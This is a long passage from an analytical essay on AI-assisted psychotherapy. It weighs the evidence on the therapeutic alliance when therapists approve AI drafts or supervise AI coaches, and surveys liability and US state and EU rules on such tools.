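Clients who are already improving may think more warmly of their therapists, so a correlation between alliance and outcome can't show that a good alliance makes people better. The correlation was stronger when researchers measured the alliance near the end of treatment (0.30) than in the first five sessions (0.22). Flückiger and colleagues expected this, since two things measured close together usually correlate more strongly. They also cite several studies that followed clients from session to session and found that a change in the alliance tended to come before a change in symptoms.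 *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes a pooled analysis in which the alliance and symptoms were linked in both directions over the first seven sessions. A good alliance probably helps clients improve, and also partly reflects improvement they have already made.

Even if the whole correlation between alliance and outcome were causal, a design that lowered the average alliance by half a standard deviation would worsen outcomes by 0.14 of a standard deviation. If clients' scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had a standard deviation of five points, that would be 0.7 of a point, compared with the 3.5-point difference between Therabot's users and the waiting list. A small loss of alliance across all clients therefore shouldn't determine the choice of design. But a client who feels deceived and leaves treatment loses far more than 0.7 of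 a point, and that loss may not be visible in an average.

### Words the therapist did not write

Suppose the client wakes to a message from her therapist that begins, "That sounds like your hardest night yet, and you stayed with it." She takes this as a sign that her therapist read about the night and thought about her. If an AI drafted the sentence, the therapist may have thought about her for a minute, or may have pressed "send" between two other clients. Therapists have always borrowed phrases from manuals and supervisors, but choosing one took some attention. An AI draft is already warmly worded, so the therapist can send it without that attention.

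Koko, an online peer-support service, tried this kind of help on a large scale. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The model drafted replies that human helpers could edit before sending, and about 30,000 messages went out this way. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those people had written alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko still withdrew the feature. Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt weird and empty.

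Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without their consent. Morris replied that the company had not paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge, that the feature was opt-in and that users knew about it. But the opt-in he described was for Koko's helpers, who could choose whether to use the drafts. Critics thought that the people asking for help should have had the same choice, and that an independent ethics board should have reviewed the test first.

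The Koko episode is at best suggestive evidence about the alliance. Morris reported it in a series of tweets and gave no figures for the drop after people found out. Faster replies may also have raised the ratings. And Koko's users were writing to strangers, so they had less of a relationship to lose than therapy clients do.

#### The same message with different labels

To isolate the effect of an AI label, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed people identical medical advice and changed only its supposed author. In two experiments with 2,280 participants, published in 2024, they attributed the advice to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. Participants found it less empathetic and less reliable under either AI label than under the physician's name. A therapist's approval of an AI draft may therefore not make it feel like her own words to a client.

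In nine experiments published in 2025, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues asked 6,282 people to describe an emotional experience and then showed each of them a reply written by AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when told that a person had written them. This difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings.

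Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but labeling a reply as AI made them feel less heard. That would explain why Koko's messages could be rated highly and still disappoint people who learned how they were written.

The participants in these experiments were not in treatment with the person named as the author. A client who has known her therapist for a year might not mind an AI-assisted message, or might mind it much more than they did. Participants also knew from the start who the author was, whereas a client may find out about the AI months later and begin to wonder whether it helped write her therapist's earlier kind messages.

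#### Clients who found out

In September 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on therapists who had used ChatGPT without telling their clients. One client, whom the magazine called Declan, was in an online session when his therapist accidentally shared a screen. Declan watched the therapist type his words into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. Another client, Hope, had gone into therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people. When she wrote to her therapist about the death of her dog, the therapist sent a consoling reply but left in the chatbot's opening line, which offered a more human and heartfelt version.

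Reporters look for striking cases, so these stories can't show how often this happens. Hope's therapist chose to send the AI's text, and Declan's therapist chose what to repeat, so both were humans in the loop. But a therapist's approval of the words didn't help the relationship once the client discovered that the therapist had hidden where they came from.

Whether or not the law requires it, a therapist who uses AI drafts is better off telling her clients at the start. Her messages may then feel slightly less warm, but it would be much worse for clients to find out later that she had hidden it. She could also let the AI draft the practical parts, such as the steps of an exercise, and write the comforting sentences herself, since people seem to mind AI most when a message expresses care.

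*Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026), a meta-analysis of 40 samples with 2,864 participants, provides some support for this division. Alliance correlated with outcome at 0.21 overall, and agreement on the tasks of treatment predicted outcome better (0.25) than the bond did (0.12). Clear instructions might therefore help the part of the alliance that matters most in online treatment, whoever drafted them. No one seems to have tested this with AI drafts.

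### When the client bonds with the software

Under a human-on-the-loop design, the client knows she is talking to a program, so an AI label does not surprise her. She may still become fond of the program.

In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave the short form of the WAI to 1,205 people with signs of anxiety or depression who had installed the chatbot Wysa within the previous five days. They replaced the word "therapist" with "Wysa" in the form's twelve statements, which clients rate from one to five. The average was 3.64, close to the score that Therabot's users gave. The average for the bond alone was 3.98, compared with 4.00 in a study of outpatient therapy and 3.80 in one of group CBT.

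The company that makes Wysa took part in the research, and the sample was unrepresentative. Fewer than 2% of the 67,215 new users invited ended up in the results, and people who disliked the app were unlikely to stay and rate it. Only 226 answered again three days later, and their scores had not changed significantly. Wysa sent only replies that its staff had written beforehand, so this kind of attachment doesn't require a language model.

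The subscores are more informative than the total score. The table lists them alongside the correlations from the meta-analysis of internet treatment.

| Part of the alliance | Wysa users' average, out of 5 | Correlation with outcome in internet treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | 3.98 | 0.12 |
| Goals | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Tasks | 3.33 | 0.25 |

Wysa scored highest on bond, and users gave their lowest rating, 2.92, to the statement that the sessions had made them clearer about how they might change. In other programmes, bond is the part of the alliance that correlates least with outcome. This may not hold for chatbots, but it is a reason not to treat a high bond score as a sign that treatment is working.

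#### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing?

The highest-rated statement, at 4.40, was "Wysa and I respect each other." A person who agrees with this may believe that the program respects her, or she may mean that it is polite or has never made her feel stupid. When the statement is about a human therapist, a researcher can ask the therapist as well, but a program has no opinion of the client to report.

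Agreement on goals raises a similar difficulty. Flückiger and colleagues give an example from CBT for generalised anxiety, in which a client tells his therapist that he trusts him as the expert and will do what he says. The therapist doesn't accept this as agreement and says they need a common understanding. It emerges that the client is a little afraid of the thought diary he is supposed to keep and also thinks it is silly. By the end they are closer to real agreement than when the client offered to obey. A chatbot that accepts whatever goal the user types could score highly on agreement without any such discussion.

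Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, reviewed 28 studies and knew of no standard definition of an alliance with a chatbot. Researchers mostly borrow scales made for human therapists. In one of the studies, participants rated their alliance with a chatbot much higher than others rated theirs with a self-help book. If readers can report an alliance with a book, some of what these scales measure doesn't require another person. The scores can still be useful. On a version written for apps, higher scores were associated with more use of the app and a larger fall in distress. But a score of 3.98 for software and a score of 4.00 for a therapist don't measure the same thing.

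#### What happens to the bond with the therapist

An AI coach might bring a client closer to her therapist by helping her practise what they agreed, but she might also tell the coach things she would otherwise have told the therapist. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, found hints of both when they gave Romanian university students a chatbot to use between four weekly group sessions. The students had mild symptoms, and 17 completed the programme. In a later focus group, some said they found it easier to open up to the chatbot than to the group, because a program couldn't judge them. Others found the chatbot impersonal and repetitive. One student who really liked it still thought the group had helped much more, because saying aloud that she had a problem calmed her.

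The students' problems were mild, and the programme lasted only a month. The attachment might be harder to handle in someone lonelier, like the Wysa user who called it "the only person that helps me". If her therapist later decided that the coach was reinforcing her avoidance and switched it off, the therapist would be taking away something she had come to depend on. A coach that is always patient could also make a therapist who insists on exposure seem harsh, so Cross and colleagues' worry that language models reassure when treatment calls for challenge applies to the alliance too.

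A therapist who approves every message doesn't have this kind of rival. But if she approves AI drafts that are too soft, her clients will think she is too soft herself.

### What the therapist learns between sessions

Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots as go-betweens for clients and therapists in *Relational Mediators*. They interviewed 12 therapists and 12 clients who had grown up in China, and showed them mock-ups of 12 possible features. Most of the clients were LGBTQ+. Clients described how much work it was to explain their lives to a therapist who knew little about people like them, and to start again when a new one took over. One client wanted more of an ongoing presence between sessions. A therapist pointed out that clients may send messages, but therapists don't necessarily have to answer.

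With the client's consent, software could ease both problems by giving a new therapist the background and keeping a record of the week. When the client with panic disorder arrives on Friday, her therapist might say, "I saw that Monday night was rough." Many clients would feel remembered. But the participants were reacting to pictures of an imaginary system, so their hopes are a guide to what clients want, not evidence that a go-between would deliver it.

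The benefit also depends on the therapist having read the conversation. In a human-in-the-loop design, the client can be fairly sure of this, because no reply would have come otherwise. In a human-on-the-loop design, she may wrongly assume it. If she told the coach on Monday that she had nearly given up on therapy, and her therapist opens Friday's session with a cheerful question about homework, she may think her therapist read it and didn't care.

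Even a therapist who reads everything a client tells the assistant can misuse it by bringing up a painful subject too early. Clients often take weeks to raise such a subject, and choosing when to do so is part of learning to trust someone. A therapist who raises it before the client is ready takes that choice away. She might do better to ask whether the client wants to discuss anything from the week, and wait.

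### Knowing that the therapist can read

What people write depends on who they think will read it. In the example from Flückiger and colleagues, the therapist eventually asks whether the client's wife is reading his thought diary. The client had thought of discussing it with her but isn't sure he should. A therapist with access to a client's chats is a similar reader, though usually a more welcome one.

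The student pilot is a small test of what people share when they have a choice. Its chatbot kept conversations private unless the student shared them or flagged them as inappropriate, and nobody flagged any. The typical student had three conversations and shared none. The paper's averages imply that the whole group had about 74 conversations and shared 31. One student had 26 of those conversations and shared them all, while the other 16 students shared about five of their 48.

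Tulbure and colleagues suggest that students didn't share when the chatbot's answer had been enough for them. That may be true, though some may not have bothered to press the button. Worry about being seen or judged may also have played a part, since students asked who might see their transcripts and several valued the chatbot because nobody was judging them. The students' facilitators ran small groups, and a client might share more with her own therapist.

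With Grow Therapy's coach, by contrast, the therapist can read everything unless the client turns on private mode. If clients resemble these students, few will change the default in either direction, so it will largely determine what the therapist sees. Open access lets the therapist see more and perhaps notice danger that the software missed. But a client who writes with her therapist in mind may leave things out, such as the nights when she skipped the exercise, and the therapist would then get an incomplete account of her week even after reading the whole transcript.

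Participants in Quan and colleagues' interviews wanted fine control over what they shared. One therapist thought clients would feel safer opening up if they could share at their own pace. A client could, for example, let her therapist see the exercises automatically and decide about the rest one conversation at a time. This reduces safety somewhat, since the therapist can't follow up on what she can't see, and it makes the automatic check for danger more important. The client also has to understand whichever setting she uses. A therapist at a university told Quan and colleagues that many students there didn't trust their counsellors, and people like them may assume that others can read their words even if the screen shows that the words are private.

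When a therapist approves each AI reply before it is sent, the client knows who will read her message, as with an email, so she has no reason to feel watched. But she has no chance to try out a thought before her therapist reads it, and the students seem to have valued that chance.

### When the software ends the conversation

The automatic pause is probably the feature of a supervised coach that is hardest on clients. Suppose a client who has talked to the coach every night for a month writes that she doesn't want to be here any more. The coach gives her a phone number and shuts off until her therapist restores it. The pause is meant to protect her, but she may feel rejected, as if she were too much for even a machine to handle.

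If an honest sentence ended the conversation, she may also learn to write only that she is "a bit low" next time. That would harm the safety check as well as the alliance, because the check relies on what she writes. Clients who were never in danger can learn the same thing from false alarms, such as when the coach cuts them off in the middle of a panic attack. This is an inference from how people usually respond to rejection, as no published study seems to have asked clients what a pause felt like or whether they wrote differently afterwards.

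A therapist can repair much of the damage if she acts soon. She can explain that a fixed rule stopped the chat, say she is glad the client wrote what she did, and ask what it was like to be cut off. Therapists deal with such misunderstandings in ordinary treatment, and a client who sees one resolved may trust her therapist more. But the therapist can't begin the repair until she sees the alert, and if she then leaves the coach switched off without explanation, the client may take it as a punishment. Warning clients about the pause before they first use the tool would help.

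A pause should leave the client feeling less shut out if a person gets in touch, as Lyra Health's care team is meant to do. One therapist in the go-between study also stressed connecting people in crisis with suitable help immediately.

When a therapist has to approve each reply before it is sent, a client who writes in despair at 11 p.m. and hears nothing until morning may also feel rejected. If the therapist has said that she sleeps at night, her silence is probably easier to forgive than a conversation that stops because of something the client wrote, but it is just as lonely at the time.

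### How the designs compare

No published trial appears to have compared clients' alliance with their own therapist under the two designs. Most studies of therapy chatbots don't measure alliance at all. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviewed 14 studies, and its summary gives alliance results for only two. Neither is the study of Limbic Care in NHS group therapy, whose patients also had human therapists. Tulbure and colleagues didn't measure the alliance in their pilot either, and call this a significant gap.

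The closest evidence comes from blended therapy, in which clients see a therapist and also work through an online programme. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression*, a systematic review, describes two studies that compared blended with face-to-face therapy. In one, clients' ratings of the alliance at six weeks predicted outcome only in face-to-face therapy, but by twelve weeks they predicted it in both. In the other, the alliance predicted outcome in blended therapy but not in face-to-face therapy. These conflicting results don't clearly show that adding a programme weakens the link between alliance and outcome. They also don't show whether clients mind a therapist sending them AI drafts or reading what they told an AI coach.

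## Who is responsible, and which designs the law allows

A client who is harmed by an AI-drafted message can complain about the therapist who approved it. If a supervised AI coach sent the same message by itself, she may first have to find out whether the fault lay with her therapist, the service that ran the coach or the developer that built it. Several American states now regulate AI in psychotherapy, but their laws mostly set out what therapists and companies may do, so older rules on negligence and defective products will probably decide who pays for harm.

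### Responsibility for an approved draft

A clinician who approves an AI's output is as responsible for it as if they had written it. If the therapist of the client with OCD approves a message reassuring the client that the stove is certainly off, it is no defence that software chose the words. An American court would usually ask whether a reasonably careful therapist would have sent that message to this client.

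The rule gives therapists a strong reason to read what they approve. But it is harsh on a therapist whose employer gives her half an hour to review 60 drafts, because she is answerable for all of them. In the 30 seconds she has for each draft, she can read a short message but not the client's notes. The research on vigilance and automation bias suggests that she would miss some errors even with more time.

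Her employer may share the cost, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, but many therapists are independent contractors. The developer could argue that her failure to correct the draft was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the link between an earlier mistake and the harm. If a court agreed, the developer might owe nothing.

*Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a 2026 California bill, AB 2575, that covered anyone who develops, modifies, selects or deploys a clinical decision support system. The bill would have barred them from arguing that a professional's failure to override the system was a superseding cause of harm. It would also have protected workers from retaliation for following the system's advice or declining to.

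Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He thought its "solely based on" standard of evidence was impractical and that the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care. Both objections seem to concern the rules on retaliation, so a later bill could revive only the rule on blame.

Under current law, a clinician who approves drafts without time to read them can bear the blame while having little control. SB 947, which Newsom signed, may help her a little. From July 2027, California employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. A clinic could not dismiss a therapist just because a program had scored her as rejecting too many drafts, but it could still give her only half an hour to review 60 of them.

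### Responsibility under supervision

In a human-on-the-loop design, responsibility depends on which part of the supervision failed. Suppose a client tells an AI coach on Monday night that she has been thinking about suicide, nobody contacts her, and she harms herself on Wednesday. If the safety model did not detect the risk in what she wrote, the developer may have tested it badly. If the model raised an alert but the service had no one on duty to read it, the service bears more of the responsibility. If the therapist opened the alert on Tuesday and did nothing, or had offered the coach to a client it was plainly unsuitable for, the therapist bears much of the responsibility.

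Splitting responsibility among three parties is arguably fairer than blaming one person for everything. But the client's family would have to prove what happened from logs the company holds, while the three parties blame one another. Contracts between the therapist and the company could also shift the cost without the client knowing.

Being able to read clients' chats creates a risk for therapists too. A therapist who can open every chat may find it hard to explain why she read none, especially if reading them all would have taken 15 minutes a month. Not reading them is easier to justify if ten clients use the coach three times a week. No court appears to have decided how much of this material a careful therapist must read, so she would be wise to tell clients in writing what she reads and when.

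California's SB 903, another vetoed bill, would have put part of this division into law. Under the April 2026 version, described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 903* (2026), a therapist who chose an AI tool herself would have had to ensure that its use complied with the bill. If her employer required or authorised the tool, the employer would have had that duty and been responsible for choosing an unlawful product, but she would still have had to use the tool "in a clinically appropriate manner". The clause assigned no responsibility to the developer.

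SB 503, which Newsom signed, is mainly meant to reduce bias, but it may also make it easier to trace a developer's share of responsibility. According to Holland & Knight, from January 2027 developers of clinical decision support must give the organisations that use it a statement of its intended uses and foreseeable risks, with documentation of how it performs and how to monitor it. Those organisations must monitor its effects. After an injury, the documents could show that the developer never mentioned a known weakness, or that it did and the clinic ignored the warning.

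Colorado's new law may not change any of this. The General Assembly removed the word "liability" from the heading of the bill's main section before enacting it. The state's ordinary malpractice and product liability law presumably still applies.

### What the states allow

The National Law Review (2026) surveyed state laws on AI in psychotherapy after the California veto and found little consistency. The table sorts six of these laws by the design each comes closest to allowing.

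| State | AI drafts of recommendations or plans | AI talking with clients | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Allowed if the therapist reviews and approves them | Only while therapist, AI and client interact in real time | Human in the loop for plans, live supervision for conversation |
| Maine | Allowed if the therapist reviews and approves them | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | Human in the loop |
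| Illinois | Allowed with approval, but AI may not detect emotions or mental states | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | Human in the loop |
| Rhode Island | AI may not "determine" them, with limited exceptions | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | Human in the loop at most |
| Nevada | Generally barred, because therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks | Companies may not offer AI mental health chatbots | Neither, for clinical work |
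| Utah | The chatbot law is about conversation | Allowed if the chatbot discloses that it is AI | Human on the loop, or no clinician at all |

Vermont also requires psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional. Tennessee only prohibits representing AI as a therapist.

Colorado's HB 26-1195, which took effect on 12 August 2026, has the most detailed rule on conversations between AI and clients. According to the legislature's summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), a professional may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients "without synchronous, real-time interaction" among the professional, the client and the AI. An AI coach that conducts therapy while the therapist sleeps is therefore unlawful, even if someone reads the transcript carefully the next morning.

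Colorado does not require a therapist to approve every sentence an AI produces in a live conversation. A therapist could let an AI character talk freely in an exposure scene, as Javanbakht did with ExpandXR, because the therapist is in the room directing the scene. By a strict definition, this is a human-on-the-loop design. A counsellor who silently watches a chat from another room might not comply, because the rule requires interaction and she is only monitoring.

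The law is less clear about messages that AI drafts and a therapist approves. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) counts drafting messages about therapy logistics as administrative support, provided they contain no therapeutic advice. A comforting reply to a client's panic goes beyond logistics. If AI drafts that reply and the therapist edits and sends it, she could reasonably say that she is the one communicating and that the software only helped her write. A cautious clinic would want the state's regulators to confirm this before relying on it.

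A second clause adds to the uncertainty. Digital Health Insights (2026) quotes the act as forbidding professionals to use AI to "provide, direct, or guide" psychotherapy, including treatment planning, yet the act allows AI to generate treatment plans that the professional approves. Presumably a therapist may use an AI draft as long as she makes the decision. The research on anchoring suggests that a draft guides people even when they think they have decided for themselves, but a regulator could hardly enforce the clause against that kind of influence.

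Illinois bans the use of AI to detect emotions or mental states, and the National Law Review notes that a therapist's review and approval do not lift the ban. Software that checks messages for suicidal thinking arguably detects a mental state, so a therapist who uses it to protect her clients might break the law. Lawmakers were probably thinking of software marketed as able to detect sadness in a face or a voice. But on-the-loop supervision requires some way of noticing distress, and a ban this broad makes such supervision legally risky.

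Rhode Island's wording leaves a different gap, because a therapist who approves an AI-drafted plan can say that she determined the plan and the software only suggested it. That claim is hard to believe if she approves every plan without reading it, but to tell whether she was doing this, a regulator would have to know how she reviews plans.

No provision in the survey requires a service to read alerts, sample conversations or measure how many dangers its software misses. The states that restrict AI most require a professional's approval or presence, while Utah's main condition is disclosure. These laws give a company little guidance on how to supervise a coach well, and no clear legal benefit for doing so.

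### A coach that does not call itself therapy

Whether a supervised coach is lawful may depend on what the company calls it. Colorado exempts wellness tools, such as meditation or mood-tracking apps, if they neither diagnose nor treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they do not replace clinical care. The National Law Review (2026) guide to HB 26-1195 adds that therapists may use such tools, and behavioural health products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, if they carry the same disclosure.

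A coach like Grow Therapy's, which is not allowed to diagnose or change a treatment plan, can reasonably be called a wellness tool. But it uses CBT techniques, possibly on the same disorder for which the client is in treatment, so a regulator who reads the conversations may consider it treatment even if the company labels it a "coach".

The exemption may also give companies that want to stay within it a reason not to involve therapists. Suppose the therapist assigns the exposure exercise, gives the coach instructions for this client and reads the conversations before the next session. Her involvement probably makes the coach safer and more useful, but it also makes the coach look more like part of the client's treatment. A general wellness app with no connection to the therapist fits the exemption more easily.

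Advertising is difficult for the same reason. Colorado forbids anyone, therapist or not, to suggest that AI output comes from a licensed professional, is endorsed by one or is equivalent to a professional's services. A company that tells clients "your therapist can see your chats" is describing its supervision, but one that says "your therapist stands behind the coach" may be claiming an endorsement the therapist never gave.

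FDA authorisation is a firmer basis for exemption, because the agency has reviewed the product. But National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that many AI manufacturers try to avoid FDA regulation by positioning their products as general wellness or as software that only supports clinicians. Review takes time and money, and the wellness label lets them reach clients without it. The wellness exemption has a reasonable purpose, since a therapist shouldn't need permission to recommend a breathing app. It would do less harm if it depended on what a tool does with a client's symptoms.

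Insurance rules may push companies in the same direction. The National Law Review reports that, starting in January 2027, another Colorado law will bar health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. A company that described its AI coach as treatment to bill insurers would then not be paid, and would also lose the wellness exemption.

### Consent and disclosure

Colorado requires written consent before AI records or transcribes a therapy session. The therapist must first tell the client that she will use AI and for what purpose. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other matters does not count as consent, and neither does closing or hovering over a box on a screen. These rules suit a tool that drafts session notes, because the client can agree to the recording and the therapist still approves the note. Consent to recording does not allow AI to conduct therapy without the therapist.

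The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an older state rule for health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. If they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, the message must disclose this and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

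Under the California rule, a coach's reply needs a disclaimer, but the same words need none once a therapist has reviewed them. Lawmakers may have reasoned that patients need a warning about text that no clinician has checked. But clients such as Hope, who found a chatbot's opening line in her therapist's condolences, want to know whose words they are reading, and a therapist can comply with the rule without telling them.

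From January 2027, California will treat businesses that offer health care chatbots to consumers as health providers under its medical privacy law, including its penalties. The law will protect what a client types to the chatbot whether or not a therapist reads it.

### The fight over SB 903

The sharpest political argument about approving AI outputs has been over California's SB 903, which state senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced in January 2026. Its sponsors were associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers, along with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. In his office's statement when the bill passed, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, Padilla said that AI could be a tool for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself".

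The April 2026 version of the bill barred AI from generating recommendations, diagnoses or treatment plans without a licensed professional's approval. It banned AI entirely from detecting emotions or assessing how urgently someone needed care. AI could communicate therapeutically with clients only if the product complied with federal privacy law and was consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. The bill defined therapeutic communication broadly enough to include reassurance in response to distress.

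According to Holland & Knight, the final version now allowed AI to detect emotions and carry out triage (judging who needs care and how soon) if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. It was stricter about AI that communicated directly with clients as a therapist would, which it allowed only with FDA clearance. An AI coach presented as a wellness tool might have qualified under the April text, but under the final one it would have needed clearance if its conversations counted as psychotherapy. The bill also required informed consent before AI recorded, transcribed or screened patients, and barred companies from marketing chatbot services as therapy.

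Supporters wanted a named person to be accountable. In a letter that the Senate privacy committee quotes, the psychologists' and family therapists' associations argued that AI tools "cannot hold legal or ethical accountability" for care as a clinician must. The union's more immediate worry was the health care company Kaiser Permanente's alleged use of an automated algorithm in mental health triage. It had filed a complaint against the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026). Padilla and his supporters also wanted to protect licensed professionals from losing work to AI, which is a legitimate reason for requiring approval but a separate one from client safety.

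Opponents objected most to routine sign-off. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the Los Angeles Times that the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools while every county in the state was short of behavioural health workers. The state's medical and hospital associations opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They thought its definitions were unclear and that extra documentation would take time away from patients.

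Requiring a clinician to approve every software suggestion can create a bottleneck. Suppose a clinic receives 50 requests for therapy a day, software reads each person's questionnaire and suggests how soon to see them, and a clinician spends three minutes approving each suggestion. The approvals take two and a half hours a day, about the time of three therapy sessions. Most of the suggestions will be obvious, but the clinician's review may be the only chance to catch a dangerous mistake, such as giving a suicidal man an appointment in six weeks.

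The legislature sided with Padilla. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly on 30 August and 40 to 0 in the Senate the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September.

According to Holland & Knight, he found the bill's definitions and scope so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools not meant to replace psychotherapy. The National Law Review reports his complaint that the bill would restrict which tools clinicians could use, for example by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". He remained open to regulation and invited a narrower version.

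Newsom had a good point about screening, but "routine" covers very different decisions. The rule for suicide risk, that software may raise an alarm on its own but not dismiss one, would suit screening too. A narrower bill could let software move people up the queue on its own and require approval only when it moves them down or turns them away. That would remove much of the approval work and keep the approvals that protect people most, though the software would still have to identify people in danger to move them up.

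Padilla has said he will reintroduce legislation to stop AI from providing psychotherapy. He can do so once the new session convenes on 7 December 2026. Newsom's last term ends in January (CBS News, *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit*, 2026), so his successor will almost certainly decide whether to sign the bill.

### What AB 1979 does instead

Newsom vetoed SB 903 but signed AB 1979, which covers health care generally and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs care. It also forbids them to use AI to perform by itself functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in those functions. Scheduling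 and other administrative tools are exempt.

AB 1979 requires judgement rather than the approval SB 903 required. A planning tool that drafts a treatment plan for a therapist to accept or reject would easily meet that requirement. A screening tool that sorts requests while a clinician checks the doubtful ones might also meet it, if the clinic could show that the clinician was really deciding. The law seems to allow a supervised coach as long as the coach isn't doing a licensed therapist's job, which again depends on when coaching becomes treatment.

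A breach counts as unprofessional conduct, which the Medical Board of California and other professional boards can punish. The duty also falls on clinics, which may matter more for the therapist with 60 drafts and half an hour. A clinic that gives its staff no time to think has arguably failed to take reasonable steps towards independent judgement. This reading would place some of the responsibility on whoever sets the workload, but regulators have yet to test it. It also isn't obvious that the duty applies to a psychologist who practises alone.

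### Federal and European rules

The FDA regulates products, so it is less concerned with whether a therapist reads a particular message. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI products for mental health. According to *Today's Goldilocks Problem*, the agency warned at the meeting that such products might fail to detect suicidal thoughts, misidentify medical symptoms or lead users into unhealthy attachments. The committee discussed which products should need authorisation, what clinical evidence manufacturers should supply, and how they should monitor software that changes after release.

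The last of these questions presupposes something close to a human-on-the-loop design, in which a company monitors a product in use and corrects it. The FDA could still make a clinician's approval a condition for a particular product, and might well do so for one that diagnoses people. But according to the National Law Review, the FDA's guidance still lacks a definitive position on generative AI.

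The FDA's TEMPO pilot takes a similar approach. It lets selected manufacturers supply digital health devices to some patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, while collecting data on how the devices perform. The agency announced the participants in July 2026, and the National Law Review mentions an AI device among the products. Because the pilot relies on monitoring after release, it could show how a device performs in ordinary care, but it won't show whether having a person approve each output would have been safer unless someone sets up that comparison.

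Federal policy could also undo some of the state laws. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override much of the states' regulation of AI but to let states keep enforcing their general laws protecting children. If Congress agreed, rules like Colorado's on real-time presence might not survive, depending on how Congress treated the states' traditional power to license therapists.

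In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each output. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For therapy, Article 14 therefore presupposes at least human-on-the-loop supervision, and a clinic can also require approval of each output if the risk justifies it.

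Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, interpret the act similarly. They want clinicians to verify outputs in high-stakes work such as diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions, but say that having a person oversee every output is not always practical or necessary. They propose guidelines that match oversight to the harm a patient could suffer.

These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They would usually apply to a therapy tool only if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and then from the later date. An AI coach marketed for general wellbeing would probably fall outside Article 14, as it might fall outside Colorado's ban, and its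 maker would mainly have to ensure that users know they are talking to a machine.
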